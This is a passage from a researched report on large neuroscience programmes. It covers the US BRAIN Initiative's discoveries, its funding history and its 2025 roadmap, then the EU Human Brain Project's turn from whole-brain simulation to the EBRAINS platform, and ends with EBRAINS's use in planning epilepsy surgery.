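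There have also been medical results. *Chronic Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Versus Conventional Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Oehrn et al., 2024) tested implants that read a patient's brain signals and adjust their stimulation to match. Compared with constant stimulation, the implants roughly halved the time that four patients spent with their most troublesome symptom. The trial, supported by NIH's BRAIN grants, was small, but its implants both recorded and stimulated, as goal 6 had called for.

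Discoveries came, but the programme did not turn towards them as the plan described. In 2025, the last year of the discovery phase, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* stated that high-priority projects would "continue to focus on platform tools, technologies, and other resources". It listed the cell atlas, the connectome programme and the tools for reaching cell types as projects to sustain. It also listed a newer programme on how the brain controls behaviour, the closest of these to the original mission.

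The best defence of this is that the initiative was never meant to do all the discovering. NIH's other institutes spend far more on neuroscience, and their grantees can use BRAIN's tools to pursue whatever questions they like. If so, the second phase happened outside the BRAIN budget, and counting BRAIN grants will miss most of it. This defence is hard to test. Nobody tracks which discoveries depended on a BRAIN tool, and for a tool like Neuropixels, NIH would have to share the credit with the charities that funded it first.

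### A chip with nothing left to measure

A complete record of the wiring and activity of a mammal's brain is a long way off, so nobody can check directly whether it would produce understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the idea indirectly. They asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a microprocessor works, since engineers already understand that device completely.

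Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed it and traced all its wires, which made an exact simulation possible. This gave Jonas and Kording a perfect connectome of 3,510 transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip). They could record the state of every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. They used three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

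Then they analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains.

- They disabled each transistor in turn, as researchers study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a careless researcher might announce the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor.
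- They looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as researchers look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found some with neat, strong responses, although those transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- They averaged activity over regions of the chip and found rhythms resembling those in recordings of the brain.
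- They used a statistical method to reduce the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns. Some patterns matched real signals, such as the chip's clock, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already knew what to look for.

An engineer explains the chip in layers. Transistors form logic gates, gates form units that add or store numbers, and these units carry out a program's instructions. None of the analyses recovered that explanation. No transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong, because every game uses the same adding circuit. One game can fail while another still runs because it happens to need a part that the other doesn't use.

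One reply is that a chip is a bad stand-in for a brain. Brains have many kinds of cell, they learn, and they often keep working after losing some neurons, while a chip can fail completely when it loses one transistor. Jonas and Kording accepted that the two differ, but argued that a method should at least work on the simpler system before anyone relies on it for the harder one. That test is fair for methods that claim to be general, but less fair to the experiments that disable one part at a time, which may well work better in a system that doesn't fail so easily.

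A better objection is that the chip study's experiments were poor, even though its data were perfect. Running a game is a very complicated task for a chip. A sensible investigator would give the chip simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, and watch what changed. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) cites the chip study in support of a similar argument, that neuroscientists should carefully work out what an animal is doing, and what problem it has to solve, before looking for the neurons responsible.

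People can also work out how old chips function from photographs of their wiring, because they know what a logic gate is and can recognise one. Verstynen made much the same point about the genome project. Complete data on the chip was enough for someone with the right concepts, which Jonas and Kording had deliberately left out. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against expecting understanding to emerge from a large enough dataset, but weak evidence against collecting the dataset. The same doubt applies to AI interpretability, where researchers can already read every number inside the network they are studying.

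### A wiring map that predicted activity

A connectome did much more in the case of the fruit fly's visual system. In *Connectome-Constrained Networks Predict Neural Activity Across the Fly Visual System* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built a computer model of the pathways that flies use to detect motion. They took the connections among 64 cell types from connectome data. The data didn't include how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strongly each type of synapse acts, so the model had 734 unknown parameters.

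The researchers set these numbers without using recordings of flies. They showed the model video clips and adjusted the numbers until it could estimate how things in the clips were moving. They then compared the activity of the model's neurons with real measurements and found agreement across 26 earlier studies. For instance, the model correctly identified which cells respond to light getting brighter, which respond to light getting dimmer, and the two cell types famous for responding to motion in particular directions.

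This is an impressive success for wiring maps, but Lappalainen and colleagues also had to know that the circuit detects motion, which biologists had learned from decades of experiments on fly vision. Researchers with an equally good map of a circuit whose purpose they didn't know couldn't train a model this way. Lappalainen and colleagues could predict the circuit's activity from its wiring and purpose, whereas Jonas and Kording had the wiring and activity of their chip but did not use what they knew about its purpose.

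The BRAIN Initiative deserves little credit for this result, since the work grew largely out of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long investment in fly connectomes at Janelia. NIH did help fund the FlyWire map, which has supported a similar study. *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) used the map to simulate more than 125,000 neurons with very simple rules. When the simulated sugar-sensing neurons were switched on, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which a fly needs to start feeding.

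### The 2025 roadmap

NIH's plan for the next ten years came from inside. External neuroscientists had chaired the groups behind the two earlier plans. This time John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN office, surveyed about 100 people who work for the initiative, asked them to "dream big", and then sought comments from outside researchers, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. The result, NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025), has the date August 2025, and NIH published it that November. It sets out four "innovation domains":

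1. a knowledgebase that links the initiative's data archives;
2. therapies that act on particular types of cell in a faulty circuit;
3. human neuroscience, including early trials of new devices;
4. NeuroAI, which would use AI to study the brain and findings about the brain to improve AI.

The first domain addresses a problem caused by the initiative's success. BRAIN projects have produced nearly 12 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which NIH keeps in nine separate repositories with different standards and access rules. A researcher who wants to know how a cell's type relates to its connections and activity may need to use several of them. According to the roadmap, researchers can spend more time preparing data than doing science. The roadmap also raises concerns about upkeep, because NIH pays for the archives through grants that expire.

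Ngai told The Transmitter that he expects the volume of data to reach exabytes, or thousands of petabytes. That is plausible, since the MICrONS images of one cubic millimetre alone took up more than a petabyte, and a whole mouse brain at the same resolution would need hundreds of times as much. The plan is to agree on common standards and a shared search system in the first two years, add tools for analysing data across archives by year 5, and build an AI-powered search of everything in years 6 to 10. This is reasonable, but it means the initiative will start its second decade by making its existing products usable together.

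The roadmap calls understanding the brain one of the greatest challenges of this generation and promises five deliverables within ten years. One is "fundamental principles of brain function" that would inform both neuroscience and AI. The others are the knowledgebase, platforms for treatment, routes from the laboratory to the clinic, and brain-inspired technology. NIH has therefore kept its original goal, but it does not specify which principles, how many, or how anyone would know that they were fundamental. The roadmap has no numerical targets equivalent to the 2014 plan's 200 cell types or 10,000 controlled neurons, so it will be hard to say in 2035 whether NIH did what it promised.

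J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, made a similar complaint to The Transmitter: "It doesn't give you something to argue with." He still thought the goals were scientifically reasonable and saw the document as a thoughtful attempt to protect the initiative. He doubted that NIH could add much in NeuroAI because companies already invest so heavily there. Joshua Sanes of Harvard was more enthusiastic about human neuroscience, which he expects to be the most exciting area of basic brain research over the next decade. But he guessed that the United States would not achieve the roadmap's goals in ten years if politics continued on its current course.

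Eve Marder of Brandeis University questioned whether anyone should be writing ten-year plans when her colleagues were struggling to keep their laboratories open and did not know what would happen to funding in the next year. Moriel Zelikowsky of the University of Utah said the initiative had been a place for advanced tools and for risky questions that didn't fit elsewhere at NIH, and that under the new priorities some proposals no longer fit anywhere at the agency. If she is right, the roadmap could exclude the kind of research that the discovery phase was meant to support.

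### Where the money went

The initiative has two sources of money. Congress gives a base amount through the budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a supplement that varied yearly on a schedule fixed in advance and ended with fiscal 2026. The figures below for 2022 to 2025 come from NIH BRAIN Initiative, and those for 2026 come from the Society for Neuroscience (SfN) summary *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

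| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The BRAIN Initiative's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023. The Cures Act payment rose by $298 million that year, and Congress took the opportunity to cut the initiative's base funding by $238 million. When the Cures Act payment fell in 2024, as expected, Congress did not restore the base, and the total budget dropped by about 40%. It dropped another 20% in 2025.

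The working group had asked for $2.5 billion over the five years of the discovery phase. Congress provided $560 million in 2021, which brings the five-year total to about $2.58 billion. Before adjusting for inflation, that is slightly more than the group requested. A lack of funds can't explain why NIH didn't shift further towards discovery in 2021, 2022 or 2023, when it had more each year than the plan required. Funding collapsed in the last two years, just as researchers were finishing the big maps and could have started to use them.

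All but $4 million of the increase to $429 million in 2026 came from the final Cures Act payment, so it is less of a recovery than it looks. The money may also support fewer projects than the total suggests. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026) explained that NIH has begun to pay for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year. Each of these grants takes several years' money from a single year's budget, which contributed to a 37% fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025.

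NIH is still offering money for research on circuits. On 31 August 2026, it invited teams of three to six investigators to apply for about $1 million a year to study circuits together, but gave them only 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). A former grant holder called the timeline "crazy". A short deadline favours teams that already have a project ready, so it seems poorly suited to finding new ideas.

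The budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, remains unsettled. If Congress repeats the 2026 base, the initiative will have $234 million, a cut of 45% and its lowest budget since 2016. In the spring, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million to fill the gap, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026). That amount equals the 2022 base, so it would in effect reverse the cut Congress made in 2023.

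The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in June. The bill contains no direct Cures Act money, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The directors of the neurological institute and the mental health institute jointly lead the initiative. The neurological institute would get $62 million more than in 2026 and the mental health institute would get no increase, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Even if the whole $62 million went to BRAIN, it would replace less than a third of the $195 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 16 November. Congress has yet to agree on a final bill, and the temporary government funding law expires on 11 December,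 according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

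## The Human Brain Project's move from simulating the brain to building a platform

The European Union's Human Brain Project (HBP) ran from October 2013 to September 2023, overlapping much of the period covered by BRAIN 2025. Its founder told the public that it would simulate a human brain, but its grant agreement with the European Commission was mostly about computing platforms. After neuroscientists revolted in 2014, the project's leaders kept the platforms and combined them into EBRAINS, but they never built the simulated brain.

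### A brain within ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer. Its researchers modelled individual neurons from a small piece of a rat's cortex, connected them, and ran the model to see what the circuit did.

Markram turned to simulation out of frustration, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. Neuroscientists were publishing tens of thousands of studies a year, but he saw little progress in understanding basic brain functions or treating brain disorders. His son's autism also gave him a personal reason. He concluded that more separate experiments would not be enough and that someone had to model the circuitry of the whole brain.

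In a 2009 TED talk, Markram proposed to simulate all 86 billion neurons of the human brain and the 100 trillion synapses between them. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, adding that he would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. He suggested elsewhere that the model would help researchers discover drugs and would replace some animal experiments.

This looks more like a deliverable than "understand the brain" does, because it had an owner and a date. But it lacked a test, since neuroscientists had not agreed how much detail a simulation needs. This mattered that November, when Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, work that won a leading supercomputing prize. Markram challenged the claim in an open letter to IBM, as Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reported. He objected that Modha's simulated neurons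 were far too simple, but anyone who wanted more detail could have made the same objection to Markram's.

An article on the Weizmann USA website, written before the EU chose which projects to fund, described the HBP's goal as a working model that would reproduce the brain accurately "from the whole brain down to the level of molecules".

### What the grant said

The grant proposal had a different emphasis. It aimed "to build an integrated ICT infrastructure" (information and communication technology) for a worldwide research effort, "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" (quoted in Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*). The word "ultimately" left the date open. Simulating a brain means reproducing its parts and how they interact, whereas emulating its capabilities means building something that can do what a brain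 does, perhaps with quite different parts.

The Commission's summary of the first grant, on its research database CORDIS, gives more specific goals for the opening phase, which lasted 30 months and cost about €55 million. The main one was to build first versions of six platforms:

- neuroinformatics, for searchable brain atlases and data;
- brain simulation, for building and running models of brain circuits;
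- high-performance computing, for the supercomputers that the models needed;
- medical informatics, for finding patterns of disease in hospital patients' data;
- neuromorphic computing, for hardware with circuits inspired by neurons;
- neurorobotics, for connecting brain models to simulated robots.

The plan therefore included infrastructure from the start, and one of its six platforms was for simulation. Yet Scientific American described the EU's award as money for Markram "to build his simulated brain", which is how he had presented it.

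The selection process encouraged this. The Commission department responsible for digital technology ran the competition, partly because officials feared that European industry was falling behind the United States. It wanted two "flagship" projects that would justify about €1 billion each. Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director, described a feedback loop in which people kept asking for a more exciting version of the proposal, until even the scientists repeated the larger promises. He asked what politician wouldn't love to announce, "We Europeans are building a brain". Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't part of the project, said in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* that he doubted the HBP would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

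The planners thought the two promises fit together because they believed neuroscientists already had most of the data they needed but lacked a way to combine them. In *Brain in the Shell*, Haueis and Slaby traced this view through the project's planning documents from 2013 and 2014. Researchers would collect some new data from mice and humans, look for general principles in existing studies, and use those principles to predict missing facts, such as which neurons connect to which. They would then test the predictions on a simulated brain, in a virtual laboratory with virtual brain scanners.

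If that diagnosis was right, neuroscience most needed shared platforms, and the project could safely spend less on experiments. But Haueis and Slaby pointed out that with so few real experiments planned, many of the virtual ones could not be checked against laboratory results.

### The revolt of 2014

Planning for the second phase began in January 2014, three months after the launch. At the end of May, the three-man executive board decided to cut several parts of the project, including cognitive neuroscience, which studied how the brain handles tasks such as making decisions and controlling emotions. Its leader, Stanislas Dehaene, withdrew on 30 May. According to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, he complained of bureaucracy and a lack of open reviewing, and saw no reason to rewrite a project that had only just begun. In all, 18 laboratories left.

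On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists sent the Commission a letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). More than 750 had signed by September, and the total later passed 800. The signatories included May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October for discovering cells that track an animal's position. They wrote that the project was "not on course" and had narrowed its approach too far. They wanted an open review by named reviewers, and an outside committee to make sure the recommendations took effect. If the Commission could not arrange this, they wanted it to give the money to broad neuroscience research instead. They also pledged not to apply for "partnering projects", the research that national governments and other funders would pay for alongside the Commission's core grant.

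The boycott was a serious threat because partnering projects accounted for half of the planned budget of €100 million a year. It also endangered the platforms directly, because a database of brain research needs data from brain researchers, and many of them were now refusing to take part.

Frégnac and Laurent (2014), two neuroscientists who had joined the project early on, set out the scientific complaint most fully in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* They wrote that the HBP was becoming "an expensive database-management project with a hunt for new computing architectures". The second-phase plan limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases, which record where things are in the brain but not what they do. They thought large simulations made little sense without detailed data to constrain them and precise hypotheses to test, and neuroscientists had neither a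 full wiring map nor a hypothesis that the simulations could check. Edvard Moser made much the same objection in Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*.

Frégnac and Laurent also complained that databases of brain function had no common format, which is a good reason to build infrastructure. They objected to a plan in which databases and simulations replaced the experiments that would show whether the models were right, not to databases or simulations as such.

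Supporters of the HBP compared it to the Human Genome Project and to CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory. Frégnac and Laurent rejected both comparisons. The genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological problems, while CERN's members share large instruments built to collect new data and test careful hypotheses. A particle collider gives physicists measurements they can't get anywhere else, but the HBP's platforms would mostly process existing data, so a neuroscientist with a good laboratory had less need for them.

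The HBP's members replied that the project was "not a funding mechanism" and could not include all relevant work. They hoped to unite neuroscientists by "building technologies that everyone, including the signatories of the open letter, finds useful", according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. The grant had indeed promised platforms, but many neuroscientists thought they had joined a different kind of project. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the letter, called the HBP a narrow computing project that "contrary to how it was sold" had no realistic plan for understanding brain function.

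Markram said that the critics were a minority of the project's members and that their complaints about transparency were groundless. According to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Renewed criticism for Human Brain Project*, he suggested to the BBC that the letter might be the work of Mainen, one of the scientists whom the cut had moved out of the core project. Some of the protesters had lost money or influence, and they may have objected to that as much as to the science. But this is a weaker explanation for the many signatories who had never been part of the project.

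The revolt also stayed within one discipline. Karlheinz Meier, who led the computing and robotics section and sat on the executive board, said his section was happy.

Frégnac and Laurent saw three ways forward. The Commission could remove neuroscience from the project and rename it. It could split the project in two, with a separate organisation to fund research on the brain. Or it could restore experiments to the existing project and change who ran it, which they thought would be hardest.

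### The mediators' report

The HBP's board of directors chose mediation in the autumn of 2014. Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany, chaired a committee of 27 scientists and managers from inside and outside the project. They published their report in March 2015. (Pipa and colleagues date it to March 2014, which can't be right, since the open letter came four months after that.)

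Of the mediation committee's 27 members, 25 agreed with the critics on nearly every point. One of the 25, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the open letter, but the committee also included members of the HBP. The mediators found that Markram and two colleagues had controlled how the project divided its money among 112 institutions, and that some of the money went to their own work. Markram also belonged to all the boards that were supposed to advise him. In a separate report that month, the Commission's own reviewers also called for "important corrective actions", according to Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* (2015).

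On the science, the mediators made six main recommendations:

1. Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the time available.
2. Concentrate on fewer activities.
3. Develop several models that complement one another and cover different scales of the brain, and specify, build and test the IT platforms needed to run them.
4. Bring cognitive and systems neuroscience back into the project.
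5. Reserve part of the budget for open competitions, to bring in research from outside.
6. Communicate the mission and objectives clearly and faithfully.

The recommendations changed what simulation meant for the project. The mediators wanted a set of partial models instead of one model of the entire brain. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) described this as breaking the simulation into smaller, better-defined IT problems. An engineer can write a specification for software that runs a model of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, but not for software that simulates a whole brain when the necessary level of detail is in dispute.

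The mediators' recommendations also conflicted. They wanted fewer activities, but they also wanted to restore a whole branch of neuroscience and admit newcomers. EU funding had shrunk and national agencies were reluctant to contribute, according to Research Professional News. The leaders couldn't satisfy everyone by adding money, so they had to give some goal lower priority. Simulating the whole brain was the obvious candidate because critics trusted that goal least.

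### What the project changed

In February 2015, shortly before the mediators published their report, the board of directors voted to abolish the three-man executive committee, and a 22-member board took over. Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

The project also held a competition for research in systems and cognitive neuroscience, which opened in May 2015. By September, four projects had won and were to share €8 million, according to FLAG-ERA's *The Human Brain Project at a glance* (2015), a set of slides for the project's funders. They covered how people recognise objects using several senses, memory for events, the activity patterns behind sleep and waking, and consciousness. The HBP expected its next two-year grant to be €89 million, so cognitive neuroscience had come back with roughly a tenth of the budget.

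The HBP set up six co-design projects to connect this research to the platforms. In each, scientists and engineers worked together on one part of the infrastructure, so that the scientists' needs would shape the engineers' specification. The project's leaders had learned from the boycott that research has to drive the infrastructure, "or else there will be no users", in the words of the slides.

Co-design helps keep engineers from building tools that nobody needs. But the first users were the HBP's own neuroscientists, who depended on the project for money. Their requests could show what funded partners would use, but were a less reliable guide to what independent laboratories would choose.

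Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the Commission, wrote that it had "responded in full" to the recommendations. Mainen thought the mediation had gone quite well and had supported the critics, but he told Science|Business in September 2015 that he couldn't yet tell whether the project would adopt the scientific recommendations (*Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*). The record is mixed on the first recommendation, to set concrete objectives. The HBP's slides that month still listed a "working simulation of the brain" as something it would develop, without specifying a date or level of detail.

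### From six platforms to EBRAINS

A few slides later, the HBP said its next step was "from platforms to a research infrastructure". Amunts, Ebell and colleagues (2016) explained in *The Human Brain Project* that the project had adjusted its objectives after an outside review to emphasize infrastructure more explicitly. Its primary objective was now to build a European infrastructure for brain science, and the Commission had endorsed that objective.

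The economists who wrote about the project for Medical Xpress (2023) treat this as a new aim dating from the 2015 reorganisation, whereas Amunts and colleagues wrote that the review had "confirmed" an existing one. The wording of the 2013 grant supports Amunts and colleagues, since it put infrastructure first. But the economists are right that something important had changed. In 2013 the infrastructure was a means to understand the brain and eventually match its abilities, and by 2016 the project could present the infrastructure as its main result.

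The HBP opened its six platforms to users in 2016. Katrin Amunts, the scientific research director, later admitted that they were "rather independent" at first. Users could enter all of them through one website, the Collaboratory, but this didn't make their contents compatible. A researcher might want to take measurements from a brain atlas, use them to build a model, run the model on a supercomputer and connect it to a simulated robot. Each step involved a different platform, so the data had to be in a form that the next one could read. The researcher would also need to know where each measurement came from, which the HBP tried to record in a shared catalogue, the KnowledgeGraph.

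The project also needed a permanent owner. Amunts and colleagues warned that the core project had neither the design nor the funding to deliver a full-scale working research facility, even though the project had just confirmed infrastructure as its primary objective. They expected member countries to supply and pay for some of the facility's parts. They also planned a separate legal body, partly so that no single institution would control the project again.

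In January 2018, the project won €50 million, half of it from the EU, for supercomputing tools and data storage. In 2019, the HBP's partners founded the planned legal body, a non-profit association in Brussels called EBRAINS, which was also the name of the combined platforms. In June 2020, the HBP announced that the association would take over coordination from EPFL, where Markram had started the project, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020).

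The same announcement described the last phase, which had €150 million to spend by 2023. Research would focus on brain networks, their role in consciousness, and artificial neural networks, while the project expanded EBRAINS as its "lasting contribution" to science. The announcement did not mention simulating an entire human brain. Teams on the platforms began to use shared data standards, and the project reorganised some teams around scientific problems instead of disciplines.

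This worked only in part. Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist on the HBP's board, said in 2023 that there was still "a lot of work to be done" and that neurorobotics had no link to the clinical research. He was otherwise pleased with the platform and said his own clinical trial would have been impossible without it.

Jirsa's research is also an example of how simulation changed within the HBP. He builds "digital twins", which combine scans of one patient's brain with a mathematical model. His trial, which began in 2019, tests whether they can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. These models usually treat a large population of neurons as a unit, so they need much less computing power than Markram's approach. Pipa and colleagues noted that most researchers could not simulate whole brains cell by cell. A digital twin can cover the whole brain and be useful to a doctor, but it is not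 the simulation that Markram described in 2009.

### Did infrastructure cause the quarrel or settle it?

One reading of this history is that infrastructure caused the trouble. The platforms were in the first grant, and the 2014 plan protected them while cutting cognitive neuroscience. *A research infrastructure almost no one wanted*, which draws on about 60 interviews and direct observation of the project, supports this reading. It finds that building infrastructure can disrupt research, that scientists may not want the result, and that funders can be unhappy with it too. It also points to confusion about what the HBP was, since it was both a research network of about 600 scientists and an engineering project with a product to finish. Scientists in a network expect funding for good questions, which a manager with a product to deliver may see as distractions.

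The study's title overstates its account, however, because the study also describes neuroscientists' desire for a large shared platform, going back to the 1990s. The HBP got started because this desire coincided with the Commission's enthusiasm for research infrastructure, but many neuroscientists did not want the HBP's particular platform under its managers.

The other interpretation is that the focus on infrastructure resolved the dispute. Even critics such as Dayan and Mainen fully supported the HBP's goals of providing computing tools, combining data and building mathematical models. The mediators kept the platforms and asked for clearer specifications. Researchers who disagree about how the brain works can also use the same database, but to share a single simulation they would have to accept one theory of which details matter. John Ngai of the BRAIN Initiative said in 2023 that the change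 of direction had produced a valuable tool.

The timing supports this second reading. If infrastructure itself had been the main grievance, making it the primary objective should have prolonged the revolt, but the open conflict died down. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the leadership changed at the same time and some opponents had left. Pipa and colleagues found that the field remained partly polarised.

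The signatories seem to have objected mainly to replacing neuroscience with infrastructure, and to a small group having the power to do so. They could accept infrastructure as a service alongside research, with different people in charge. But researchers who accept a platform may still never use it.

Because of the settlement, the project also didn't have to choose its scientific questions. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who wasn't involved, complained that the HBP never had a list of reasonable questions to address: "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project and didn't see one. Frégnac was still a member in 2023, nine years after his article with Laurent. He praised some of the applications but said he saw only "bits of the brain."

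Building platforms was a written goal of the HBP from the beginning, so this is not a simple case of goal displacement. The project kept that goal, which was in its grant agreement, but gave up on simulating the whole brain, the promise that had made it famous, without clearly saying so in public. Its closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, sums up the original goal with a line from 2012, that the project "should lay the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research. The quotation is genuine, but most people who had heard of the HBP in 2013 would have described its goal differently.

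### What became of whole-brain simulation

The Blue Brain Project continued separately in Switzerland, mostly with Swiss government money. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram and a large team finally published a full account of their rat model, which contained about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that other laboratories had measured, without being tuned to match each one. This was an achievement for bottom-up simulation, but a human brain has almost three million times as many neurons.

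Several years after Markram's 2019 deadline, the team built a model of a larger region of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons, only about one twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

Other groups have come closer by simulating either a human brain in less detail or a smaller animal's brain. *The Human Digital Twin Brain in the Resting State and in Action* (2022), from a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a simulation with up to 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. Its model neurons were very simple and its connections were estimated from brain scans, so Markram's objection to IBM's cat brain simulation would apply here too. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons in much more biological detail. The simulated fruit fly brain, based on the FlyWire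 map, is smaller still, but its wiring was mapped neuron by neuron from a real animal.

None of these is a cell-by-cell copy of a human brain, and the fly model is the best evidence of what such a copy would need. It worked because researchers had first spent years tracing a complete connectome. Frégnac and Laurent had said in 2014 that simulations needed this kind of data, much of which the HBP's planners had hoped to predict rather than measure.

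EPFL closed the Blue Brain Project at the end of 2024. Markram helped to found its non-profit successor, the Open Brain Institute, which offers Blue Brain's models and software through an online platform. Other researchers can use the platform to build and run their own simulations.

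## EBRAINS after the Human Brain Project: use, assessment and funding

EBRAINS has run for three years since the Human Brain Project ended. By September 2023 the project's engineers had built most of the platform they had promised, and the European Commission's reviewers later praised it. It is harder to tell how many scientists outside the project rely on EBRAINS, or what they have learned about the brain by using it. Its main EU grant ends on 31 December 2026, and the next one isn't due to start until June 2027.

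### What a researcher can use

A free EBRAINS account gives researchers access to a brain atlas, a data catalogue, simulation software and large computers. Pipa and colleagues describe these resources in their 2024 assessment of the HBP.

Researchers made the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas from postmortem brains. They cut the brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cells, scanned the slices and reassembled the images in three dimensions. The borders between brain areas vary from person to person, so each of the atlas's roughly 200 maps gives the probability that a point belongs to a particular area. The atlas also includes BigBrain, a single brain reconstructed at near-cellular resolution and published a few months before the HBP began. A scientist who finds unusual activity in a scan can look up data on that area's receptors, genes and connections.

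The catalogue, called the Knowledge Graph, lists more than 1,000 datasets along with models and software. Curators put each dataset's description into a standard format and link the dataset to programs that can analyse it. The work is slow, but it addresses Frégnac and Laurent's 2014 complaint that databases of brain function had no common format. Japan's national brain project, Brain/MINDS, is adopting the same format.

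The simulators work at different levels of detail. NEURON and Arbor can model the shape and electrical behaviour of single cells, while NEST simulates large networks of simpler neurons. The Virtual Brain, the basis of Jirsa's digital twins, treats the neurons in each region as one population. Researchers can connect it to NEST to simulate one region neuron by neuron within a rougher model of the rest of the brain. NEST and NEURON are older than the HBP, so their popularity is weak evidence of what the project added.

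For bigger jobs, EBRAINS offers computing and storage at five centres in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. It also provides access to SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two computers with circuits modelled on neurons.

### From a patient's scans to an operation

The HBP's supporters often cite its work on epilepsy, which is the clearest example of brain data leading to a practical result. Drugs fail to control seizures in about 30% of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove or destroy the tissue where the seizures start, but Viktor Jirsa, who leads the research, told MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Neuroscience* that only 30–65% of these operations succeed. Surgeons can place only a limited number of electrodes in a patient's brain, so they may miss part of the seizures' source.

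Jirsa's team calls each patient's digital twin a Virtual Epileptic Patient. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a review article, sets out the method:

1. The team uses one MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions and another to estimate how strongly nerve fibres connect them.
2. It represents each region with a set of equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure.
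3. It adjusts the equations until the model reproduces seizures that doctors have recorded with electrodes inside the patient's brain. The regions that the model needs to be most prone to seizures are the likely source.
4. It removes those regions from the model and runs it again, to predict whether surgery would work.

This takes about 48 hours once the scans are done. EBRAINS provides the atlas in which the team places each patient's data.

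In *Delineating epileptogenic networks using brain imaging data and personalized modeling* (2023), Wang, Jirsa and colleagues first tested the method on 53 patients whom doctors had already assessed. About 60% of the regions the model identified as sources of seizures matched the doctors' conclusions. It's hard to judge how good that result is, because doctors often misidentify these regions themselves.

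The 25 patients who later had surgery provide better evidence. Among those whose seizures stopped, an average of 3% of the regions the model identified lay outside the tissue that surgeons had removed. Among those who still had seizures, the average was 41%. According to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*, many of those remaining regions may have been real seizure sources that the surgeons missed. But surgeons may have removed more tissue in the successful operations, which would lower the percentage even if the model were poor.

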